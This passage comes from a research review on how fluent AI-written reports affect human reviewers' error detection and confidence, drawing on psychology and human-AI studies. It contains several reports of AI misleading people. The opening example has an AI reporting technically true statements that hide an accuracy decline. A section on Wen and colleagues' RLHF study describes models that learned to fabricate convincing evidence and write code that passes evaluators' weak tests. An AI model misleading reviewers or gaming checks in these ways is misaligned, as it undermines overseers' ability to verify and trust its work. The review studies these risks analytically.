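Averages can also hide a decline. Suppose the developer releases a new version that gets all 950 of the other records right but only 10 of the 50 allergy records. Its allergy score has halved, from 40% to 20%, but the overall score is still 96%. An AI that writes the text beside the chart could report that accuracy held steady and that nine of the ten categories were now perfect, and a reviewer who checked both statements against the data would find them true.

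## How fluent writing affects the detection of errors

Fluency is the ease with which people read and understand a text. Familiar words, short sentences, clear type and previous exposure to the same statement all increase it. AI-written reports are usually fluent, which saves reviewers time. But people tend to believe statements that are easy to read, so a reviewer may miss a false statement in a well-written report even if they would have noticed it in a clumsy one.

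### Why easy statements seem true

In 1977, the psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had people rate the truth of trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The lists included false statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". In the later sessions, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements about as much as those of true ones.

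*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gathered 182 studies of the effect, published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. Knowledge does not reliably protect people from the effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* cites work by Fazio and colleagues in which repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the statements were false.

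The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. A 2010 meta-analysis estimated the difference between repeated and new statements at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53). Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had planned to update that estimate, but the original papers they randomly selected did not report enough information to recalculate the effect without questionable assumptions.

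The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that they are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz tested this in 1999 without repetition, by showing people statements in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People more often judged the easy-to-read statements to be true. The colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so ease of reading alone seems to have made the difference.

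Repetition raised the ratings of true and false statements alike in the 1977 experiment, so it probably changed people's criterion for objecting and not their sensitivity. Suppose good prose does the same and lowers a reader's suspicion of every statement by half a standard deviation. Reviewer A from the earlier example, who checked 1,000 statements of which 50 were wrong, would then catch about 32 errors instead of 40 and raise about 36 false alarms instead of 95. The half standard deviation comes from research on repetition, so it is only an illustration.

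Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used response times to study this leaning towards "true". In their model, a person gathers evidence until it is strong enough to answer "true" or "false". Repetition could start people closer to answering "true", or it could make the evidence for "true" build up faster. In an experiment, 81 people judged one-word answers to questions they had seen before. Repetition started them closer to "true" but did not change how fast evidence built up while they considered the answer. When the analysis also included the time spent reading the question, repetition did affect that speed, so people may have begun to decide before they saw the answer. A reviewer who has read a claim in a report's opening summary might likewise be inclined to accept it before reaching the evidence for it.

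Reviewers may be less vulnerable than ordinary readers because their job is to judge accuracy. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating advertising claims had no effect when people processed them with accuracy in mind. But this protection can't be complete, because the participants in 1977 were rating truth from the first session and repetition still influenced them. Reviewers also don't always read for accuracy. A doctor may read a summary in the morning to learn about a patient and not have to approve it until the afternoon, when its statements are already familiar.

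The evidence that wording affects belief is weaker than the evidence for repetition and legible type. Earlier research had suggested that people find concretely worded statements truer than abstract ones. In a doctoral thesis, Henderson tried to replicate this in two experiments and found no effect larger than the smallest one considered of interest. Well-written prose may therefore not affect readers the way repetition does.

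### The argument that AI prose hides errors

There is a more specific argument for worrying about AI-written reports:

1. Readers take good prose as a sign that the writer was careful, and therefore probably accurate.
2. Among human writers, this sign was somewhat reliable.
3. AI prose is fluent whether or not it is correct.
4. Readers who still rely on the sign will therefore miss more errors in AI-written reports.

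Psychological research shows that a statement can seem truer when it is easier to read, even if the ease comes from legible type. This only partly supports the idea that readers trust good prose because they infer that the writer took care, since nobody treats legible type as evidence of a careful writer. Readers may make that inference, or the ease itself may feel like truth. The difference matters for a reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the report. A reviewer who was inferring care can stop doing so, but the feeling of ease might remain.

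Good prose may once have been a sign of accuracy, because a writer who rereads a report to improve the sentences may also notice a wrong figure. The sign was probably far from perfect, though, since good prose also depends on the writer's education, first language and editor, and doctors often write accurate notes in a shorthand that others find hard to read.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much harm it does to rely on this sign after it has stopped working. Suppose that half of all human reports are careful, with 2% of their statements wrong, and half are careless, with 8% wrong. The average is 5%. Suppose also that 80% of the careful reports are well written, but only 40% of the careless ones. The probability that a well-written report is careful is then

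0.80 / (0.80 + 0.40) = 67%

and a reader should expect 0.67 × 2% + 0.33 × 8% = 4% of its statements to be wrong. Now an AI produces reports that are all well written, and 5% of its statements are wrong. A reader who applies the old rule expects 4%.

This mistake does little damage. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 2.12, considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and sets the best criterion for the error rate they expect. If they correctly expect 5%, they miss 14% of the errors. Expecting 4% raises the miss rate to about 16.5%. If good prose had been a much better sign, found in 90% of careful reports and only 10% of careless ones, the reviewer would expect 2.6% and miss about 22%. If the AI got only 4% of its statements wrong, the old rule would happen to give the right answer.

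The argument therefore describes a serious problem only if good prose was a strong sign of accuracy, or if it affects readers in some way other than changing the error rate they expect. It could affect them through the feeling of ease, or by leading them to skip the comparison with the source. The calculation leaves out skipped comparisons because it assumes that the reviewer examines every statement.

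Better evidence supports the claim that AI prose is fluent whether or not it is correct. Stoiacovici and colleagues make this claim about clinical drafts, and cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries. Reviewers rated the AI and physician summaries as equal in overall quality, although the AI summaries contained more errors, mainly omissions, and had more potential to cause harm. Omissions test the claim especially well, because removing a fact needn't make the remaining sentences less clear.

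In some AI systems, though, fluency and correctness are related. Wrong answers from the language models that Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied often contained visible signs of error, at least before the models were trained on human approval. One answer defended option A at the start and option B at the end, an error that a reader could have caught without opening the source.

### What a direct test would need

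Sánchez, who searched the medical literature in July and August 2026, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The studies described below don't test it directly either, because each changes something else along with the fluency of the text.

To test this directly, an experimenter could give two groups of reviewers the same report with the same errors, written well for one group and clumsily for the other. Both versions would need the same length, order and apparent confidence, because longer explanations can by themselves raise readers' confidence. The experimenter would also need to count false alarms as well as misses. Half of each group could be told that an AI wrote the report, and the other half that a person did, to see whether the AI label weakens the effect of fluency. If it does, the effect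 probably depends partly on how readers judge the writer, as well as on how easy the text is to read.

Fluent writing can also help reviewers find errors, so its overall effect is uncertain. A contradiction between two figures is easier to see in two short sentences than in one long one. Readers who aren't struggling with the grammar have more attention left for the facts, whereas clumsy prose might tire reviewers even if it also makes them suspicious.

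Which effect is stronger may depend on how much work it takes to check a claim. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps more in reading scans because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose requires much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. A reviewer who has no time for that may instead judge the diagnosis by how convincing the text is.

### Answers trained to win approval

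*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI answers can become more convincing without becoming more correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, this training may reward the model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

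In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, and they had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), so most people could have read only about a fifth of it in that time. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

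Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one that imitated judgements of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

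| Task and reward | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues call a miss, the approval of a wrong answer, a false positive. They calculated false positive rates only from the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in misses doesn't come from a change in question difficulty. Training hardly changed how often the model was correct.

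The evaluators probably became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more generous. In the programming task, their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, and their error rate rose by 14.4 points. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. Evaluators who had only become more generous would have approved more correct programs too.

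Lack of effort doesn't explain the change either. Evaluators used the full three minutes for the reading task both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people.

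In the reading task, fluency in a broad sense seems to be part of the explanation. The model had invented evidence before the training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After the training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. One answer defended a false claim about academic publishing with made-up statistics on economic growth, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. But the changes went beyond prose style. An argument with a fabricated figure contains a different error from one that contradicts itself, so the experiment did not hold the errors constant.

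The programming result goes against a simple fluency account, because the wrong programs were harder to read after the training. They had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that divide a program into understandable steps. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code lost their best means of finding errors and relied on their own tests. The wrong programs often passed all of these tests, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluators' tests.

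### A challenge to the training setup

These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and early 2024, very small by 2026 standards, and the way Wen and colleagues trained them is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the training had cut off the reading passages after a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score only how good an argument sounded. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to be correct.

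When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both models the full passage, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

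Wen and colleagues replied that they intentionally limited the reward model's information, because the human judges in an earlier study didn't have the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had other aids, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction. Their objection seems fair, because the claim was that ordinary training produces misleading answers, and a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer.

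The challenge covers less than its title may suggest, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. For programming, they report that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. That might explain why the programs became harder to read, but the researchers did not test a corrected version.

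The challenge also doesn't change the finding that people with three minutes and access to the source approved more wrong answers from the trained models. If the model and the reward model both lacked the source, the reading experiment is a fairly good test of what happens when text improves only in how convincing it sounds. It remains uncertain how often normal training produces such text. Safety researchers worry about this possibility because this kind of training can select for errors that people don't notice.

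### Teams that checked published research with ChatGPT

Reviewers in real jobs usually have more than ten minutes. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams between February and November 2024 and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science paper. The teams tried to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, looked for coding errors, and proposed further tests of the findings.

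Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked and could also read everything themselves. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, the data or the code, though they could ask ChatGPT for a summary. Brodeur and colleagues trusted the teams to follow this rule.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
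| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, average per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, average per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could in theory affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing a main variable. Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that human-only teams found about one more major error per team than AI-assisted teams did (p = 0.006). The groups did not differ significantly in the number of minor errors they found.

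The AI-led teams' result is what one would expect if reviewers need the source material. These teams saw only ChatGPT's answers, so they would have had trouble finding errors even if the answers had been badly written. The comparison between AI-led and AI-assisted teams also isn't conclusive on major errors, because the simple averages differ significantly but the adjusted estimates do not (p = 0.25).

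The AI-assisted teams are more relevant to the question of fluency because they had the same access to the source as the human-only teams. They may have read ChatGPT's clear account of the code and looked less closely at the code itself. They may also have had less time to look for errors because they spent some of it writing prompts. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more found more errors, which doesn't support the idea that reading more of its output makes people miss errors. With so few teams, though, the difference could be due to chance.

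Human-only teams found more major errors in total than AI-assisted teams, but they were not clearly better at finding the errors that the organisers already knew were in the papers. On average, teams missed 85% of these known errors. AI-assisted teams missed about 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, with a confidence interval from 5 points fewer to 14 points more. AI-led teams missed about 15 points more than human-only teams, a significant difference.

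False alarms did not differ significantly between the groups. This makes it unlikely that the human-only teams found more major errors just because they objected more readily, although the estimates are imprecise. Participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they did, so some teams may not have tried very hard.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Models have since become much better at working with code, so the figures for AI-led teams are weak evidence of how many errors a current model would find. People's behavior with a capable assistant and full access to the source may have changed less, but this experiment can't show whether it has.

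### Reading a draft without checking its facts

The regular AI users in the Romanian hospital survey reported checking 70% of their drafts line by line. They most often used AI for referral and discharge letters (79% of users) and discharge summaries (70%). The next doctor to read such a document often hasn't seen the patient during the episode it describes and may have no reason to doubt it.

The users' average trust in the accuracy of AI was 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 73% said they were concerned about factual errors, almost the same share as among colleagues who did not use AI regularly. Users who trusted AI more tended to check less, but the correlation was only moderate (ρ = −0.31). Users who had come across a clinically relevant error said they checked 74% of their drafts, compared with 64% for those who hadn't. They may have become more careful after finding an error, or they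 may have found one because they checked more.

Even the 70% may overstate how much these users verified. The figures are self-reported, and checking a draft line by line doesn't necessarily mean comparing each line with the patient's record. Someone who judges each line by whether it sounds right can be misled by fluent prose. Stoiacovici and colleagues therefore recommend checking drafts against the record.

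An experiment with doctors suggests that people miss errors even in drafts they edit. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care physicians answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

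Some doctors must therefore have edited a draft and left the error in it. They may have adjusted the tone or added a greeting and felt they had reviewed the message. If so, a hospital that counts edited drafts as checked will overestimate how much its doctors verify. But the experiment doesn't show that the quality of the prose caused this, because no group of doctors received the same errors in badly written drafts or in drafts by a colleague.

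Invented references are an extreme case of text that looks right but is wrong. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would repay part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on a system for penalising welfare recipients. The published report cited works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte then issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a language model. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

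An invented reference can have the same form as a real one, with an author, title, year and publisher. Reading more attentively therefore doesn't help unless the reader knows the literature or looks the work up. Chris Rudge, the University of Sydney researcher who reported the errors, knew the literature. He noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Nobody at Deloitte or the department had corrected the references before publication. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had tried to look them up, so the case doesn't prove that good formatting deceived a careful reviewer. Everyone may equally have assumed that someone else had checked.

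## Overconfidence after reading a report

Reviewers' confidence after reading a report matters, as does the number of errors they catch. A reviewer who misses an error may look again or ask a colleague if they feel unsure, but will sign off on the report if they feel certain.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose a reviewer gives 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 85%. If 85 are right, her average confidence is accurate. If only 60 are right, she is overconfident:

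gap = average confidence − share correct = 85% − 60% = 25 points

A report can widen the gap between a reviewer's confidence and her accuracy without causing any new mistakes. Suppose she first sees a bare list of findings, feels 70% confident in her verdicts and gets 60% right, a gap of 10 points. An AI then adds a paragraph of reasons to each finding. Her verdicts stay the same but her confidence rises to 85%, so the gap grows to 25 points. This does harm later, when she approves findings that she would have rechecked at 70% confidence.

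The average gap between confidence and accuracy can hide errors that cancel out. A reviewer might be 90% confident in half of his verdicts and 50% confident in the rest, but right 70% of the time in both halves. His average gap is zero, although his confidence is 20 points too high in one half and 20 points too low in the other. Researchers therefore often group judgements by confidence and average the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is 20 points for this reviewer.

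It also matters whether people are more confident when they are right. For example, two reviewers might both be 85% confident on average and right 60% of the time. The first is 85% confident in every verdict. The second is 90% confident in her right verdicts and 77.5% confident in her wrong ones, so she could find every mistake by rechecking the 40% of verdicts she is least sure of. A common measure of this ability is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The second reviewer's AUC is 1, and the first's is 0.5, which is chance level.

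The psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguished three forms of overconfidence in 2008:

- Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, such as believing you caught nine of ten errors when you caught six.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking that you did better than other people. It could lead a reviewer to dismiss a colleague's objection.
- Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is correct, such as calling a statement "definitely true" when statements you are that sure of are often false.

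### Trusting the report and trusting one's own check

A reviewer who approves a draft may be confident because the author seldom makes mistakes, or because he checked the draft and found nothing. Suppose the draft contains a serious error with probability q, and his check would find that error with probability h. If the check finds nothing, and never raises a false alarm, the probability that the draft is sound is

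(1 − q) / [(1 − q) + q(1 − h)]

If 20% of an AI's reports contain an error and a reviewer catches 40% of those, a report in which he finds no error has an 87% chance of being correct. A reviewer who knows the AI's error rate but thinks he catches 90% of the faulty reports will be 97.6% confident. So will a reviewer who judges his own checking correctly but thinks only 4% of the reports are faulty. Seeing the AI's track record would correct only the second reviewer, because the first already knows the error rate and needs to learn how many errors he misses.

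### Programmers who missed hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check the work of AI agents, programs that carry out a whole task from one instruction. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. Some had skipped the check on purpose, because little depended on the result or they were short of time. Others realised only afterwards that they had not checked carefully, as one did when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Some described long exchanges in which they kept approving commands and asking for fixes but checked only whether the final result worked.

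The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, its code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In the other two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

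Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. In the first round of three tasks, it was 4.30 when they had and 4.12 when they had not, and in the second it was 4.22 and 3.94.

Some of this confidence was reasonable at first. Participants who found nothing wrong had to guess how often the agent produced hidden defects. It produced them in half of the tasks where the first version passed the checks, which is probably more than most people expected. But participants saw their results after the first round, and their average confidence on silent-defect tasks still barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. They became less overconfident because the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%.

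Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each check broke down.

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
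| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A test with a cancelled charge is more relevant to the task, but the faulty code would pass that too. A charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would reveal the defect, because the total should be 0 and the faulty code would return 50. Evidence is diagnostic if it would look different depending on whether the defect exists. When a check would pass either way, h is zero for that defect and the reviewer should be no more confident than before. The same applies to a safety test that a dangerous model would also pass.

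The last step is to interpret the evidence. Someone who runs the refund test and gets 50 still has to realise that the answer should have been 0. Participants failed at this step in only five tasks, so they would have found at most five more defects by interpreting their evidence correctly. In 34 tasks, they never produced evidence of the defect. In the 35 tasks where they did, they fixed the defect 26 times. At that rate, running the right tests in the other 34 would have led to about 25 more repairs. This estimate is probably too high, because people who think of the right test are likely to be better programmers.

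The table also shows that participants knew about four of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Even if they were highly confident in all four of those solutions, they were also highly confident in at least 30 of the 39 where they had not recognised the defect.

The researchers tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and took heart and breathing measures with a watch. Neither reliably indicated poor checking. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes paused fewer times per minute when they fixed the defect. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and not the other, the eyes paused more often during the successful task. The heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between successful and unsuccessful tasks. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

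Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more closely related to whether they caught the defect than their confidence ratings were. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. People may know when they have checked less carefully than usual, yet feel no less sure of the result. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, and someone who has just found a defect has an obvious reason to call the check thorough.

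Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The overall rates also depend on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Nobody reviewed a colleague's code, so the experiment does not show that an AI's work makes reviewers more overconfident than a person's.

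### Longer explanations

The programmers could see and test the code. Reviewers who have only an AI's explanation must judge from that text, and a longer text can make them more confident even if the answer is the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The answers to each person's 40 questions came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, all old models now. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers.

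People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the range from low to high model confidence, and so probably included more hard questions than people expected. But people were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was about 0.59 or 0.60 for each model, barely above chance. The models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about their reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

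In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it, with no explanation. People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident after none. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

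The worked example shows this pattern, where a paragraph of reasons raised only confidence. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so people may have responded to the reasons rather than the length. Either way, most of them lacked the knowledge to evaluate what they read. A reviewer with the source material could check the extra reasons and might then do better with the longer version.

People did pay attention to expressions of doubt. They were least confident when the explanation was worded as "not sure" and most confident when it was worded as "sure". In the subset of judgements where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But these people were no more accurate when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves; they could see that an answer was doubtful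 but did not know a better one.

### Confidence when the AI is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In its first study, 359 people solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People tend to answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some puzzles and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others.

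People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could use the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Some of them may not have surrendered their judgment, since someone who had already thought of 10 cents and opened the chat to check would also count as following the AI. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore better evidence of harm than the 79.8% figure.

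People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77.0% vs. 65.3%). This difference does not measure confidence in wrong answers, because participants gave a single rating at the end for all seven puzzles, and the chatbot had been right on about half of them. It therefore does not by itself show that using the AI raised confidence "even following errors", as the paper's abstract reports. The third study (450 participants) is more informative because participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. It compared puzzles where the chatbot was available with one where it was not.

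The table treats a confidence of 77% as an expectation of getting 77% of the answers right.

| | Confidence | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, no AI | 65.3% | 45.8% | 20 points |
| First study, AI available | 77.0% | about 51% | 26 points |
| Third study, no AI | 77.5% | about 53% | 25 points |
| Third study, AI available and right | about 82% | 74.4% | 8 points |
| Third study, AI available and wrong | about 82% | 37.7% | 44 points |

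In the first study, the chatbot also improved accuracy by about 5 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened by about 6 points rather than 11.7. In the third study, the gap hardly widened, averaging 26 points when the AI was available and 25 when it wasn't. People solved about 56% of the puzzles with the AI available, but their errors were now concentrated in the puzzles where it had misled them, and they were as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. An organisation that measured only its reviewers' average overconfidence could conclude that the AI had made no difference.

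Some participants in the third study earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%, but the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly. Shaw and Nave combined the payment with the feedback, so it's unclear which helped. None of the three studies offered people advice from a human, so a confident friend who gave the same wrong answers might have had the same effect.

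### When people trust themselves too much to use the AI

Overconfidence can also make people ignore good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true, and they explained this to participants. Participants could also search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct classification.

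Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and would have got 73.3% right if they had sided with the AI every time. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, so that siding with it was no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, an interview with Moehring for MIT, describes two possible explanations. People may overrate their own information, or they may underrate the AI's, which Moehring calls AI neglect. To see how the two differ, suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false before anyone examines it. A person's evidence and the AI's then combine as

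odds that it is true = (own odds)^a × (AI's odds)^b

If the two sources are independent, a and b should both be 1. An overconfident person has an a above 1, and a person who neglects the AI has a b below 1.

Suppose the AI gives a 95% probability that the statement is true, or odds of 19 to 1, and the person's own search suggests that it is false, with odds of 3 to 1. The correct combined odds are 19 to 3 that the statement is true, or a probability of 86%. With a = 3, the person treats their own evidence as 27 to 1 against the statement, and the probability falls to 41%. With b = 1/3, the person treats the AI's odds as only about 2.7 to 1, and the probability falls to 47%. Both results are below 50%, so in each case the person wrongly overrides the AI.

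The overconfident person and the person who neglects the AI differ in how confident they are when their own evidence agrees with the AI's. The correct probability is then 98.3%, but the overconfident person arrives at 99.8% and the person who neglects the AI at 89%. A researcher who looked only at how often people override the AI could not tell them apart.

Agarwal and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing judgements that participants made with and without the AI's probability. Assuming that everyone combined evidence in the same way, they found that people gave about the right weight to the AI and too much to their own information. Participants' error rates when they were certain also suggest overprecision. Of the statements they rated as certainly true, 16% were false, and 29% of those they rated as certainly false were true.

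Participants used the AI to decide how much effort to put into each statement, spending about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it gave 50%. This was sensible, but they lost accuracy by giving too much weight to what they had found themselves.

The radiologists mentioned earlier instead showed AI neglect, giving an AI's predictions too little weight. Moehring told Krass that the radiologists weighed their own readings about correctly because they spend much of their time making such judgements and learn how far to trust themselves. The fact-checkers didn't have that experience. Telling radiologists how accurate the AI is might therefore help them more than it would help the fact-checkers, who already gave the AI's predictions about the right weight.

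A probability beside a statement is simpler than a written report, and few reports include probabilities that someone has tested and corrected. Readers of an ordinary report therefore have less reason to defer to it than these participants had. But as AI improves, overriding it does more harm. The fact-checkers worked with GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of this work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

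### What decides the direction

Overconfident people overestimate the strength of their own evidence, so they reject a report too readily when that evidence contradicts it and accept it too readily when the evidence seems to support it. The fact-checkers had memories and search results that sometimes contradicted the AI. Most of the programmers who missed a defect had no evidence except passing tests, which seemed to support the agent's code.

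Overconfident reviewers may therefore accept or reject too much, depending largely on whether they can find evidence against a report. A specialist with the source material can often form a different opinion from the report's and may then cling to it. A reviewer who knows only what is in the report will rarely find anything that contradicts it, so overconfidence will usually lead that reviewer to accept too much. This is an inference from comparing different experiments, since none of them varied access to evidence while measuring overconfidence. Whether the bias does harm also depends on whether the report is correct, because a reviewer who stubbornly rejects a wrong report has still made the right decision.

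People who judge their own abilities realistically can still give an AI too much weight because they overrate it. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

People can also become too certain by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a reviewer and an AI both read a doctor's note and both conclude, from the same ambiguous sentence, that a diagnosis is 75% likely. Their agreement adds no evidence, so the probability is still 75%. A reviewer who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by 3 to 1 and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who make this mistake. They still benefit from the AI's advice when they share little evidence with it, but they do worse than they would alone when the overlap is moderate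 and the AI is weak. The radiologists Moehring described to Krass made the same mistake and became less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

A person can therefore give an AI too little weight and still be too certain after agreeing with it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also treats trust in the AI and awareness of shared evidence as separate quantities. General advice to trust AI less would probably have made the fact-checkers less accurate. It might not have helped the programmers much, because they had already done more than the required check in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. They usually lacked a test that the faulty code would fail.

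## Reading safety evaluations and explanations of AI models

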